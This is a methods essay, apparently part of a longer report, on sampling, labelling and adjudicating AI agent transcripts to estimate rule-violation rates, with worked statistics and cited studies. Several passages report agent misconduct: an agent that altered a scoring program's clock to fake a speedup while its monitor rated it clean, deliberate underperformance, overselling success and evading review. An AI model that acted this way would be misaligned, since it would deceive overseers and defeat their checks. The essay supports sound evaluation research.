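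Krishna and colleagues then discarded random parts of the labels and recalculated the scores. With half the units, the ranking of the summaries still correlated with the full ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%, close to the 41% expected from simple sampling theory when the data is halved.

That result is encouraging, but it depends on errors being common. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial labelling may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, and say that the summaries they studied had many. Most agent transcripts have few violations per step. The sampling was also simulated. The annotators had judged every unit and knew the whole document, whereas someone who receives only a sample of turns has to learn the context just to judge those turns.

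Newer work on agents uses both approaches. For *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people rated 117 whole runs on six aspects of the agent's work, and their rate of agreement was about 0.70 on one part of the data and 0.67 on the other. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has labels for each step of runs that can last hundreds of steps. The labels record which subgoals the step aimed at, whether each was feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress on it or completed it. The argument for labelling steps is that the final state of the computer doesn't show how the agent got there, which is also true of the forbidden edit in the coding run.

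### The context a sampled turn needs

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested the effect of showing annotators less of the conversation before the turn they judge. Crowdworkers judged a system's response in each of 40 conversations about film recommendations. Some judged whether the recommended film was relevant to the request, and others judged how useful the response was. The table shows kappa between annotators.

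| Earlier conversation shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

With 40 responses, each kappa could easily be off by 0.2, so the differences are only suggestive. The fall in the last row may have come from the user's next message, which the usefulness group also saw and which could be hard to reconcile with what came before.

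A bigger concern is that annotators who saw none of the earlier conversation rated more responses as relevant, probably because they had no evidence to the contrary. In specification work, the same bias would make a model look more compliant than it is. Labelling more turns would not help, because the new labels would have the same bias.

Automated judges of phone agents show a similar leniency. In *iOSWorld* (2026), four people and two versions of an automated judge graded runs against a checklist. One version saw the whole run, while the other judged it step by step. The step-by-step version gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from the people, and wrongly passed 188 checklist items. The whole-run version wrongly passed 79 items and wrongly failed 69, so its errors nearly balanced.

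A small amount of well-chosen context may be enough. Siro and colleagues found that annotators who saw only the first message in which the user asked for a film gave ratings about as consistent as those who saw the full conversation, with much less effort. This probably worked because users in that dataset usually state one preference early and keep to it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a similar method for its automated monitors, splitting a transcript into chunks and repeating the first five messages with each one. In the coding run, every chunk would then show the ban at step 3, but not necessarily a later message that lifted it.

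When a clause depends on the earlier record, an annotator can safely judge a sampled turn only after reading everything before it, so sampling saves very little reading. A single random turn falls on average halfway through the episode. With m random turns, the annotator has to read as far as the last one, which falls on average m / (m + 1) of the way through.

| Random turns per episode | Share of the episode to read | Time, if the whole takes 35 minutes |
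|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17.5 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 28 minutes |
| 20 | 95% | 33 minutes |

Annotators who reach the last of 20 turns have read nearly the whole episode, so they might as well give a verdict on all of it.

Annotators in Krishna and colleagues' study were slower when they started on a new document. In a separate test without highlighted hints, they took a median of 41 seconds per unit overall, but 116 seconds for each of the first five. Anyone who labelled only five units would have done most of the learning but gained little of the later speed. Almost all the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source first.

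### How much a second turn from the same episode adds

Learning an episode's context takes a lot of work, so labelling many turns from each episode saves effort. But turns from the same episode tend to resemble each other. If a model flatters the user once, it will probably do so again in that conversation, so the tenth turn adds less information than a turn from a new episode would.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

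design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of turns from each episode, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the labels of two turns from the same episode, which is 0 if the turns are unrelated and 1 if all turns in an episode always have the same label. Dividing the number of labelled turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would be equally informative.

Suppose a team labels 2,000 turns and ρ is 0.2. If it draws 20 turns from each of 100 episodes, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 417 independent turns. If it draws 4 turns from each of 500 episodes, the design effect is 1.6 and the estimate is as precise as one from 1,250 independent turns. When 2% of turns break the clause, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

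Spreading the sample therefore gives three times as much information for the same number of labels, but annotators have to learn the context of 500 episodes instead of 100. Suppose each label takes one minute once the annotator knows the context. The middle columns of the next table show how many minutes of work are needed for the equivalent of one independent turn.

| Time to learn each episode's context | 4 turns per episode | 20 turns per episode | Cheapest number per episode |
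|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2.4 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 5.6 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 13.6 | 12.0 | 11 |

The last column is calculated as √[(c / t) × (1 − ρ) / ρ], where c is the time needed to learn the context and t is the time per label. In this example, sampling 20 turns is better than sampling four only when the context takes more than 20 minutes to learn, which is over half of the 35 minutes allowed for reading a whole episode.

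The right ρ depends on the clause. With a violation rate of 2% and a ρ of 0.2, one violating turn raises the chance that another turn from the same episode also violates the clause to about 22%, which is plausible for a persistent habit such as flattery. For isolated breaches, ρ is close to zero. It is about 0.002 if 30% of episodes contain two violations in 200 turns and the rest contain none, so drawing 20 turns from one episode loses almost no precision. But random turns will then rarely include a violation.

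A team can avoid guessing ρ by calculating its margin of error from whole episodes. The usual method, a cluster bootstrap, draws episodes at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. *AlphaDiana* (2026) uses it to measure the uncertainty in agreement between two people who labelled agents' errors on reasoning problems. The 42 runs covered 40 problems, and each run had 17 yes-or-no labels. Agreement was 86.8%, with an interval of 84.5% to 89.2% from resampling whole problems. Treating all 714 labels as independent would have given almost the same interval, 84.3% to 89.3%. Agreement on one type of error evidently did little to predict agreement on another type in the same run.

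That won't always be so, and very small numbers of episodes are risky whatever the bootstrap shows. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model's labels with one person's on 56 steps, but the steps come from only 8 runs. At a ρ of 0.2, they would give about as much information as 25 independent steps, and one unusual run could shift the result considerably.

### Using a judge to decide which episodes people read

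To estimate the share of episodes with a violation, annotators have to read whole episodes, but the team can choose these by two-stage sampling instead of purely at random. An automated judge first screens every episode. Annotators then read a random sample of the flagged episodes and a separate random sample of the others.

Suppose that a judge screens 10,000 episodes and flags 500. People read 200 of the flagged episodes and confirm a violation in 120. They also read 400 of the 9,500 unflagged episodes and find violations in 4. The estimate is a weighted average:

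estimated rate = W₁p₁ + W₀p₀

- W₁ and W₀ are the shares of all episodes that the judge flagged and did not flag, here 0.05 and 0.95.
- p₁ and p₀ are the shares in which people found a violation, here 120 / 200 = 0.60 and 4 / 400 = 0.01.

The result is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0395, or 3.95%. Flagged episodes account for 3.0 percentage points of this, so a team that read only those would miss about a quarter of the total. Pooling the readings without weights would give 21% (124 violations in 600 episodes), which is far too high because people read a much larger share of the flagged episodes. To correct for this, each flagged episode they read counts for 2.5 episodes in the estimate and each unflagged one for 23.75.

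Those weights make the estimate for the unflagged part very uncertain. The four violations represent an estimated 95 in the whole collection, and finding one more or one fewer would change that estimate by 24.

| Violations found in 400 unflagged episodes | Estimated violations in all 9,500 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 95 | 3.95% |
| 8 | 190 | 4.9% |

Finding 4 violations in 400 unflagged episodes is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.5% among such episodes, or roughly 25 to 240 violations that the judge missed. The judge may therefore have caught anywhere from 55% to 92% of all violations. The 95% interval for the overall violation rate is about 3.0% to 4.9%, and nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the unflagged episodes. Even if people had found no violations in the 400 episodes, up to about 70 could plausibly have remained among the unflagged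 episodes.

All of this assumes that the human verdicts are correct. If annotators wrongly flagged only 1% of clean episodes, they would report about four finds in 400 even if the judge had missed nothing.

The method is still efficient. The 600 readings take 350 hours at 35 minutes each and give a margin of error of about 1.0 percentage point. With 600 episodes drawn entirely at random, the margin would be 1.6 points, and the team would need about 1,500 readings to match the two-stage result. If the judge's flags were no better than chance, the margin would be about 1.8 points, slightly worse than ignoring the judge, but the estimate would still be right on average.

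That protection depends on drawing both samples at random after the judge's prompt is final. If a team revises the prompt until the judge agrees with a set of human labels, those labels no longer show how the judge performs on other episodes.

The unflagged sample should also include episodes that look clearly clean, because judges' mistakes are not limited to borderline cases. In one METR run, an agent asked to speed up some code instead changed the scoring program's clock so that time seemed to pass a thousand times more slowly. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and described the work as valid optimization. METR also found that monitors seldom give scores between 0 and 10, which makes it harder to pick out a middle group of doubtful episodes for extra reading.

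Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine many cheap machine labels with a few human ones. It starts with the judge's rate for all episodes and corrects it with the average difference between human and judge on a random sample:

estimated rate = judge's rate + average of (human label − judge label)

Labels are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In the same collection, the judge flags 5% of episodes. Suppose people read 600 episodes drawn at random from all 10,000 and find that the judge wrongly flagged 12 and missed violations in 6. The correction is (6 − 12) / 600, or −1 percentage point, so the estimate is 4.0%.

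The margin of error is about 1.4 points, smaller than the 1.6 from human labels alone but larger than the margin from two-stage sampling. A refined version, which gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable, lowers it to about 1.2. A bad judge widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. Two-stage sampling does better in this example because it assigns more readers to the flagged episodes, where a verdict is hardest to predict. Prediction-powered inference is more useful when a team already has a random sample of human labels, or when the judge gives a probability or a severity score instead of a flag.

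### What real projects did with unflagged transcripts

Published collections of agent misconduct usually come from a search, and researchers' knowledge of the transcripts the search did not select varies by project.

METR's MALT, released in October 2025, contains 10,919 agent runs with labels for conduct that undermines a test, such as exploiting the scoring system or deliberately underperforming. To find real examples, METR looked for suspicious scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had a model classify some transcripts. People then reviewed every run with a behaviour label. Of these, 171 were unprompted, and 1,505 were runs in which METR had instructed the model to misbehave. People also confirmed 1,014 other runs were benign. METR presumes the remaining 8,229 are benign, but nobody checked them thoroughly.

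METR expects about 6% of those 8,229 labels to be wrong. That would be nearly 500 runs, almost three times the number of unprompted cases that the search found. The evidence for this estimate is weak. Two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, supplied 988 of the 1,014 benign runs that people reviewed, but only 4 of the 8,229 that nobody reviewed. METR doesn't explain how it calculated the 6%. In its table, 6.2% of the reviewed unprompted runs from these two models have a behaviour label, so the estimate may come from there. If so, METR is applying a rate from two models to others that may behave quite differently.

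None of this affects METR's tests of its monitors, which use only reviewed runs, and METR warns that label frequencies in MALT are not base rates. A team could estimate a base rate by reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed runs. Reading 300 of them would take 175 hours at 35 minutes each, enough to measure a 6% error rate to within about 2.7 percentage points.

Researchers who studied misalignment in real coding-agent sessions in 2026 did aim to estimate rates. They had Claude Opus 5 judge 8,600 sessions for two kinds of misconduct, overselling success and evading monitoring or review. A second model then argued against every case the judge had called severe and could overturn the verdict. On the public part of the data, they report severe evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

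The procedure corrects for false alarms among the severe cases but not for misses. The researchers say they particularly wanted to avoid false positives. They tested their rubrics on 100 random sessions and compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. At a rate of 2%, 100 sessions contain about two severe cases, too few to show how many the judge overlooks. They also acknowledge that omissions, such as an agent never launching a required review, were hard to spot because finding them requires checking the entire transcript. The published rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, like the 3.0% in the example above.

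Clustering can also extend beyond a single episode. In that study, one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agent to break. Anyone calculating a margin of error for the 1.9% should resample users, not sessions.

In October 2025, *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described a case study of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own safety tests. The team looked instead for problems that could distort a test, such as refusals and faulty tool use, and for distinctive ways in which models fail. For some of these purposes, the miss rate matters little. For example, once a reviewer has found three runs in which the same tool crashed, the team can repair the tool without knowing how many other runs it spoiled.

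A search's miss rate matters more when a team is studying conduct. UK AISI points out that its agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they misreport progress or take disruptive actions. To compare two agents on misreporting, a team would have to sample the transcripts in which its search found nothing, because the search may miss a larger share of one agent's misreports than the other's.

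Runs can also be filtered out before anyone searches for misconduct. *Failure as a Process*, for example, covers only the 1,184 failures among its 1,794 runs, which makes sense for a study of failure. If a specification project filtered the same way, its annotators would never read the coding run, because its tests passed.

### When each plan makes sense

| Plan | Conditions that favour it | Main weakness |
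|---|---|---|
| A few random turns from many episodes | The team wants the share of turns, the conduct is common, and a short context is enough to judge it | Misses rare violations and those that depend on earlier turns |
| Random whole episodes | The team wants the share of episodes and has no useful judge | Yields few violations when they are rare |
| A judge, with samples of flagged and unflagged episodes | The team wants the share of episodes, violations are rare, and the judge is fairly good | The estimate depends heavily on a few finds among the unflagged |
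| Every flagged episode | The team wants to find the worst events | Gives no rate, because nobody knows what the judge missed |
| Every episode | The collection is small, or one missed violation would be serious | Cost |

Few projects will fit a single row, because a specification contains clauses of different kinds. A team could label flattery or tone using four turns from each of several hundred conversations, with the opening request pinned above them, but it would need whole episodes to label agreed scope or disclosure. Annotators who are already reading an episode for scope can judge its tone with little extra work, provided the team weights each episode correctly when calculating the rate for tone.

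A team that doesn't know how well the judge has performed in the past could start by reading 100 unflagged episodes, which takes 58 hours. If people find violations in 10 of them, the judge is missing many violations, and the team should improve it before spending more time on flagged cases. If they find none, up to 3% of unflagged episodes could still contain a violation. In the collection of 10,000, that is nearly as many as the 300 expected among the flagged episodes, so the team would need to read more to report a reliable rate.

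When the aim is to find the worst event, reading flagged episodes works better than reading a random sample. If one episode in 10,000 contains a disaster, 600 random readings have a 6% chance of including it. Reading all 500 flagged episodes takes 292 hours and will find the disaster if the judge flagged it. METR's combination of odd scores, keywords and model classification is a sensible precaution because one method may catch an event that another misses.

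## Settling conflicts and using imperfect labels

The sampling estimates in the previous section assume that every human verdict is correct. But annotators often disagree about a transcript, and a team has to settle those conflicts before it can calculate a violation rate or score an automated judge. The settled labels will still contain mistakes.

### Six ways to reach a reference label

The table compares six methods. The times apply to the 500-transcript project described earlier, in which two people read every transcript and disagree on 200.

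| Method | Procedure | Extra time | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A third annotator reads the disputed transcripts, and the more common label wins | 117 hours | Outvotes a lone annotator who found a real violation |
| Expert adjudication | An expert compares the two labels and their evidence, then decides | 67 hours | One person's reading of a clause becomes the standard |
| Discussion | The two annotators talk for 20 minutes and agree on a label | 133 hours | The more senior or confident annotator may prevail |
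| Successive verification | Reviewers check and correct one person's labels | 167 hours per round, but saves the 292 hours of second readings | The final labels stay close to the first ones |
| Exclusion | The team removes transcripts that it cannot settle | None, but the readings go to waste | The remaining set looks easier than the task |
| Keeping every label | The team publishes all the labels, or the share of annotators who chose each | None | Careless mistakes look like differences of interpretation |

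Majority voting removes false alarms much better than it recovers missed violations. Suppose three annotators each catch 70% of the transcripts with a violation (their sensitivity) and correctly clear 95% of the clean ones (their specificity). If their mistakes are independent, the majority catches 78% of violations and clears 99.3% of clean transcripts. A rule that counts a flag from any one annotator catches 97% of violations but clears only 86% of clean transcripts.

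The rule for settling conflicts between annotators can greatly change the reported violation rate. If 1.5% of transcripts contain a violation, a single annotator would report about 6%, a majority vote would give 1.9%, and counting every transcript that any annotator flagged would give 15.5%.

Experts usually adjudicate only when two labels conflict, so they don't catch cases where both annotators made the same mistake. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang and colleagues kept the role or step whenever the annotators' answers matched exactly. Two experts settled the rest, using the task, the full history and the annotators' written reasons. But most runs in the main phase had only one label, so only the final check could catch errors in them.

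Discussion lets an annotator point out a passage that the other missed, which a vote can't do. It also takes two people's time. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who used discussion with a third annotator as a fallback, estimate that their 72 annotation tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 each, including the initial labelling.

Researchers may want to exclude cases that have no clear answer, and they may have to if their benchmark needs one correct answer per item. Zhang and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. Kunilovskaya and colleagues dropped 20 of their 61 papers, either because annotators could not settle how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because it seemed to contain more than three. Their agreement figure of 0.585 therefore covers only the 41 easier papers. They then used a model tested on those 41 to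 label 1,603 other papers, apparently without removing the complicated ones, so the model may have done worse on the 1,603 than in the test.

In the 500-transcript project, the annotators agree on 60% of transcripts. If the team excludes 50 of the 200 disputed transcripts, agreement among the remaining 450 rises to 67%, and if it excludes all 200, agreement rises to 100%. Excluding transcripts also makes the violation rate less certain. Suppose the team finds 90 violations in the 450 transcripts, a rate of 20%. The rate for all 500 could be from 18%, if none of the excluded transcripts contains a violation, to 28%, if all of them do. The team should publish that range, along with the agreement rate before exclusion.

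Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, argue for keeping every label. At least three annotators independently labelled each of 1,482 tweets for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. The researchers then trained one model on majority labels and another on probabilities estimated from all the labels, allowing for each annotator's tendencies. On the test set, the majority-label model found 60.8% of these arguments and the probability model found 70.6%.

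That is a difference of about five tweets, since the test set had only about 51 with an unstated argument. The two models also used different training objectives, and Pastor and Oostdijk call the result preliminary. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches, and they attribute most of this variation to which annotators took part, so some of the disagreement they preserved may not be about the tweets. Keeping the original labels is still worthwhile, because a team can calculate a majority from them later but cannot recover them if it keeps only the majority.

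### Verified labels and independent labels

To measure agreement for *TRAIL*, Deshpande and colleagues had reviewers check the labels on a separate set of 63 agent runs. The reviewers changed 5.63% of 444 spans (recorded model or tool calls) in the SWE-bench runs and 5.31% of 697 spans in the GAIA runs. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement between annotators.

That conclusion would be fair if two people working separately had differed on only 5.6% of spans. About 29% of the spans in the published dataset contain an error, and with errors that common, kappa would be about 0.86. If errors were rarer, the same rate of disagreement would give a much lower kappa. In the first section's example of 200 steps, the annotators disagreed on 6% of steps, but kappa was only 0.37.

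The reviewers did not work separately, however. They started from somebody else's labels, so the revision rate depends on two things:

revision rate = d × c

Here d is the share of spans that a reviewer starting afresh would have labelled differently, and c is the share of those spans whose labels the reviewer actually changes. A revision rate of 5.6% could mean that the reviewer would have labelled 5.6% of spans differently and changes them all, or would have labelled 28% differently and changes only a fifth of them.

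The value of c is probably well below 1. Reviewers may let a defensible label stand even if they would have chosen a different one. They may also focus on the errors already marked and overlook unmarked ones, as annotators do when they check a model's draft labels. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have a revision rate of zero.

Pastor and Oostdijk saw this effect in their project. Two validators, who could see the earlier labels, agreed with the original annotators more often than those annotators agreed with each other. The researchers explain that choosing among existing answers is easier than producing one, and they calculated agreement using only the original labels.

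Verification is still useful, since each correction presumably improves the dataset, but the revision rate cannot replace a test of independent agreement. A second person would have needed about 37 hours to label all 63 *TRAIL* runs from scratch. Comparing those labels with the first set would have given d directly.

### Why a ranking can survive bad labels

Annotators often disagreed about the root step in *LongRCA Bench*, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether their comparison of six automated methods depended on whose label they used. For each of the 294 runs with more than one human label, they drew one of those labels at random and scored all six methods against it. They repeated this 10,000 times. The table shows the results for the leading method, which is their own.

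| | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the final labels | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Score in the middle 95% of draws | 21.1–25.9% | 33.7–38.8% |
| Lead over the strongest rival in the middle 95% of draws | 3.1–8.8 points | 1.4–8.5 points |
| Draws in which it came first | 100% | 99.7% |
| Draws that preserved the full ranking of six | 98% | 72% |

The full ranking was less stable within five steps because three of the weaker methods were nearly tied, scoring 15.6%, 15.0% and 13.6% against the final labels. With 294 runs, the gaps between them are about two runs and four runs, so changing a few labels can reverse their order.

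A team can still rank methods correctly using labels that are often wrong, because the mistakes may lower every method's score in the same proportion. Suppose the labels mark the correct step in 63% of runs, and a method almost never matches a wrong label by chance. A method that finds the correct step 30% of the time will then score about 19%, and one that finds it 20% of the time will score about 13%. The better method still ranks first, but both scores are far too low. The gap also shrinks from 10 points to 6, so the team needs more runs to detect it.

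This works only if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the methods. If annotators and one method tend to overlook the same steps, that method gains an unfair advantage. Drawing different labels would not reveal the problem, because a mistake that all the annotators share appears in every draw. The leading method could have gained such an advantage here, because it and the annotators both used summaries from nearly the same model.

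Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither the agreement figures nor this test measures the accuracy of the final labels. The test gives good evidence that their method's lead doesn't depend on which annotator they believe, but it cannot show that the method really finds 21.8% of root steps.

### Correcting a violation rate

If a team knows how often its annotators make each kind of mistake, it can correct the violation rate. The observed rate combines the real violations that annotators catch with the clean transcripts that they wrongly flag:

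observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. With a sensitivity of 0.70, a specificity of 0.95 and an observed rate of 6%, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.65, or about 1.5%. About 15 of every 1,000 transcripts would contain real violations, and the annotators would catch 11 of them. They would also wrongly flag 49 of the 985 clean transcripts, so four out of five flags would be false.

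The answer depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. The next table shows the corrected rate when the observed rate is 6%.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.50 | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.97 | 6.4% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.99 | 10.2% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| 1.00 | 12.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% |

A specificity below 0.94 would give a negative rate, which would mean that at least one of the inputs is wrong or imprecise. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a model labels posts against the company's content policies. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. They consider a correction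 necessary once the false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured violation rate. In the example above, the false-positive rate is more than eight-tenths of the measured rate.

The team can estimate sensitivity from planted violations if annotators encounter them during ordinary work without knowing which violations are planted. To estimate specificity, it needs transcripts that several experts have reviewed exhaustively and found clean. A random sample reviewed the same way would provide both estimates without artificial cases, but at a true rate of 1.5%, 300 transcripts would contain only four or five violations. If planted violations are easier to notice than real ones, the team will overestimate sensitivity and underestimate the true rate.

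These test cases should go through the whole labelling process, including adjudication, because the correction applies to the final labels. They should also resemble the project's transcripts. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation cases with the same sampling method as the main data, since error rates measured on a set chosen for convenience may not apply elsewhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has a related problem. It used a model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and assumed that the model's error rates on pairs that included AI reviews also held for pairs of human reviews.

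The annotator's sensitivity and the rate it corrects also have to use the same unit. An annotator who notices 70% of individual violations will flag more than 70% of the episodes that contain several, so using 0.70 to correct a rate per episode would overcorrect for misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for agents that handle transactions, includes an illustrative correction with this kind of mismatch, combining a rate per turn with a sensitivity measured per type of defect. The researchers warn that the result is only an order of magnitude.

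In one of that study's tests, the judge reported no defects, and the researchers conclude that we can't infer anything about the true defect rate from a near-zero reported rate. That is right if nobody knows what share of defects the judge misses. But if annotators with a known sensitivity of 0.70 find no defects in 500 transcripts, the true rate is probably below 0.9%.

A corrected rate also needs a wider margin of error, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. In the study of AI reviewers, the researchers measured a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. They then resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for both and recalculating the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. If it is 0.2, an error of one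 percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

Measuring specificity precisely enough can take longer than the project itself. If annotators wrongly flag 5 of 100 clean transcripts, their specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, and the corrected rate anywhere from zero to nearly 6%. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 readings of clean transcripts, or more than 1,000 hours.

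Removing the false flags usually takes less work. An expert would need 20 hours to check all 60 flags in 1,000 transcripts, at 20 minutes per flag. If the expert rejects the false flags and keeps the 11 real violations, the observed rate falls to 1.1%. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.70 then gives about 1.5%. This estimate depends much less on specificity, which is hard to measure well.

Software can verify some violations without human judgement. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed boundaries, uses software checks for these and an automated judge to look for others in the remaining runs. The paper presents the mechanically verified count as a lower bound and the combined count as its main estimate. Because the judge flags too much, the paper also reports a corrected rate, but only as a sensitivity analysis. That seems sensible, since the correction's inputs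 are uncertain.

### Judges that find what people missed

Missed violations also distort the tests that developers use to validate automated judges. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain a violation, and the reference labels mark 70 of these and no clean transcripts. A judge catches 90% of the violations that people caught and 90% of those they missed, and wrongly flags 10 clean transcripts.

| | Reference label: violated | Reference label: not violated |
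|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags the transcript** | 63 | 37, of which 27 are real violations |
| **Judge clears the transcript** | 7 | 893, of which 3 are real violations |

Against these labels, only 63% of the judge's flags appear correct, although 90% are. A perfect judge would appear correct in 70% of its flags, while a judge that copied every human omission would score 100%. A developer that chose judges by this measure would therefore favour one that repeats its annotators' omissions.

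Correcting the judge's violation rate with these labels makes it less accurate. The judge flags 10% of transcripts, which is the true rate. But measured against the reference labels, it appears to wrongly flag 37 of 930 clean transcripts, so the formula lowers its rate to 7%, the rate in the human labels. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge with human labels from a random sample, would on average give the same result.

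When a model and human reviewers disagree, it is often unclear which is right until somebody looks again. In 36 industrial-maintenance runs, for example, Badave and colleagues' model found a hallucination and the human reviewers did not. An expert could review all 44 conflicts in the table above in about 15 hours, and should see the cited evidence without knowing which label came from the judge. This would recover the 27 violations that only the judge found, but it would favour the judge somewhat, because a human label can change only where the judge disagreed with it. The three violations that both missed would remain hidden. A team comparing several judges should review the conflicts from all of them, plus a random sample of transcripts on which everyone agreed.

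### What to publish with the labels

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found in a June 2026 audit that papers often leave out information readers need to judge such labels. The audit covered 2,667 annotation tasks from 2018 to 2025. Papers described how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks and gave the number of labelled items for 86.0%, but they mentioned annotator training for only 18.7% and released usable guidelines for 34.1%. Of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025, 1,103 had no agreement measure.

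For 75.6% of those later tasks, the audit found no method of settling disagreements. Majority votes settled them in 12.0% of tasks, discussion in 5.5% and expert adjudication in 2.2%. The 75.6% includes tasks with only one annotator per item and tasks where researchers averaged the ratings, so not all of these are omissions.

These percentages are approximate because a model extracted them from the papers, and even the human annotators agreed only moderately about adjudication (alpha = 0.52). Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers by searching for words related to annotation. They suspect that this favoured papers that emphasize annotation, so reporting elsewhere may be worse. Reporting was weaker in studies that evaluate models, which is a bad sign for specification work, where labels are mainly used to evaluate models.

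They recommend describing the annotators, their training and pay, the guidelines, the workload and the quality checks for every task. Labels for long transcripts need some further details:

- The version of the specification, the clauses that annotators checked, and any later rulings on what those clauses mean.
- What annotators saw, including whether they read the whole transcript and whether a model supplied summaries, flags or draft labels.
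- How many people labelled each transcript independently, and how many only reviewed existing labels.
- The four counts behind each agreement figure, for each clause, before anyone settled the conflicts.
- How many labels each method of settling conflicts decided, and how many it changed.
- How many transcripts the team excluded, why, and how the violation rate would change if they were included.
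- The raw violation rate and any corrected rate, with the sensitivity and specificity and the cases that supplied them.
- The model, version and prompt behind any automated labels.

The team should also release the original labels and citations if privacy allows. Other researchers could then repeat the resampling test with their own judges, or settle the conflicts by a different rule and see whether the results change.
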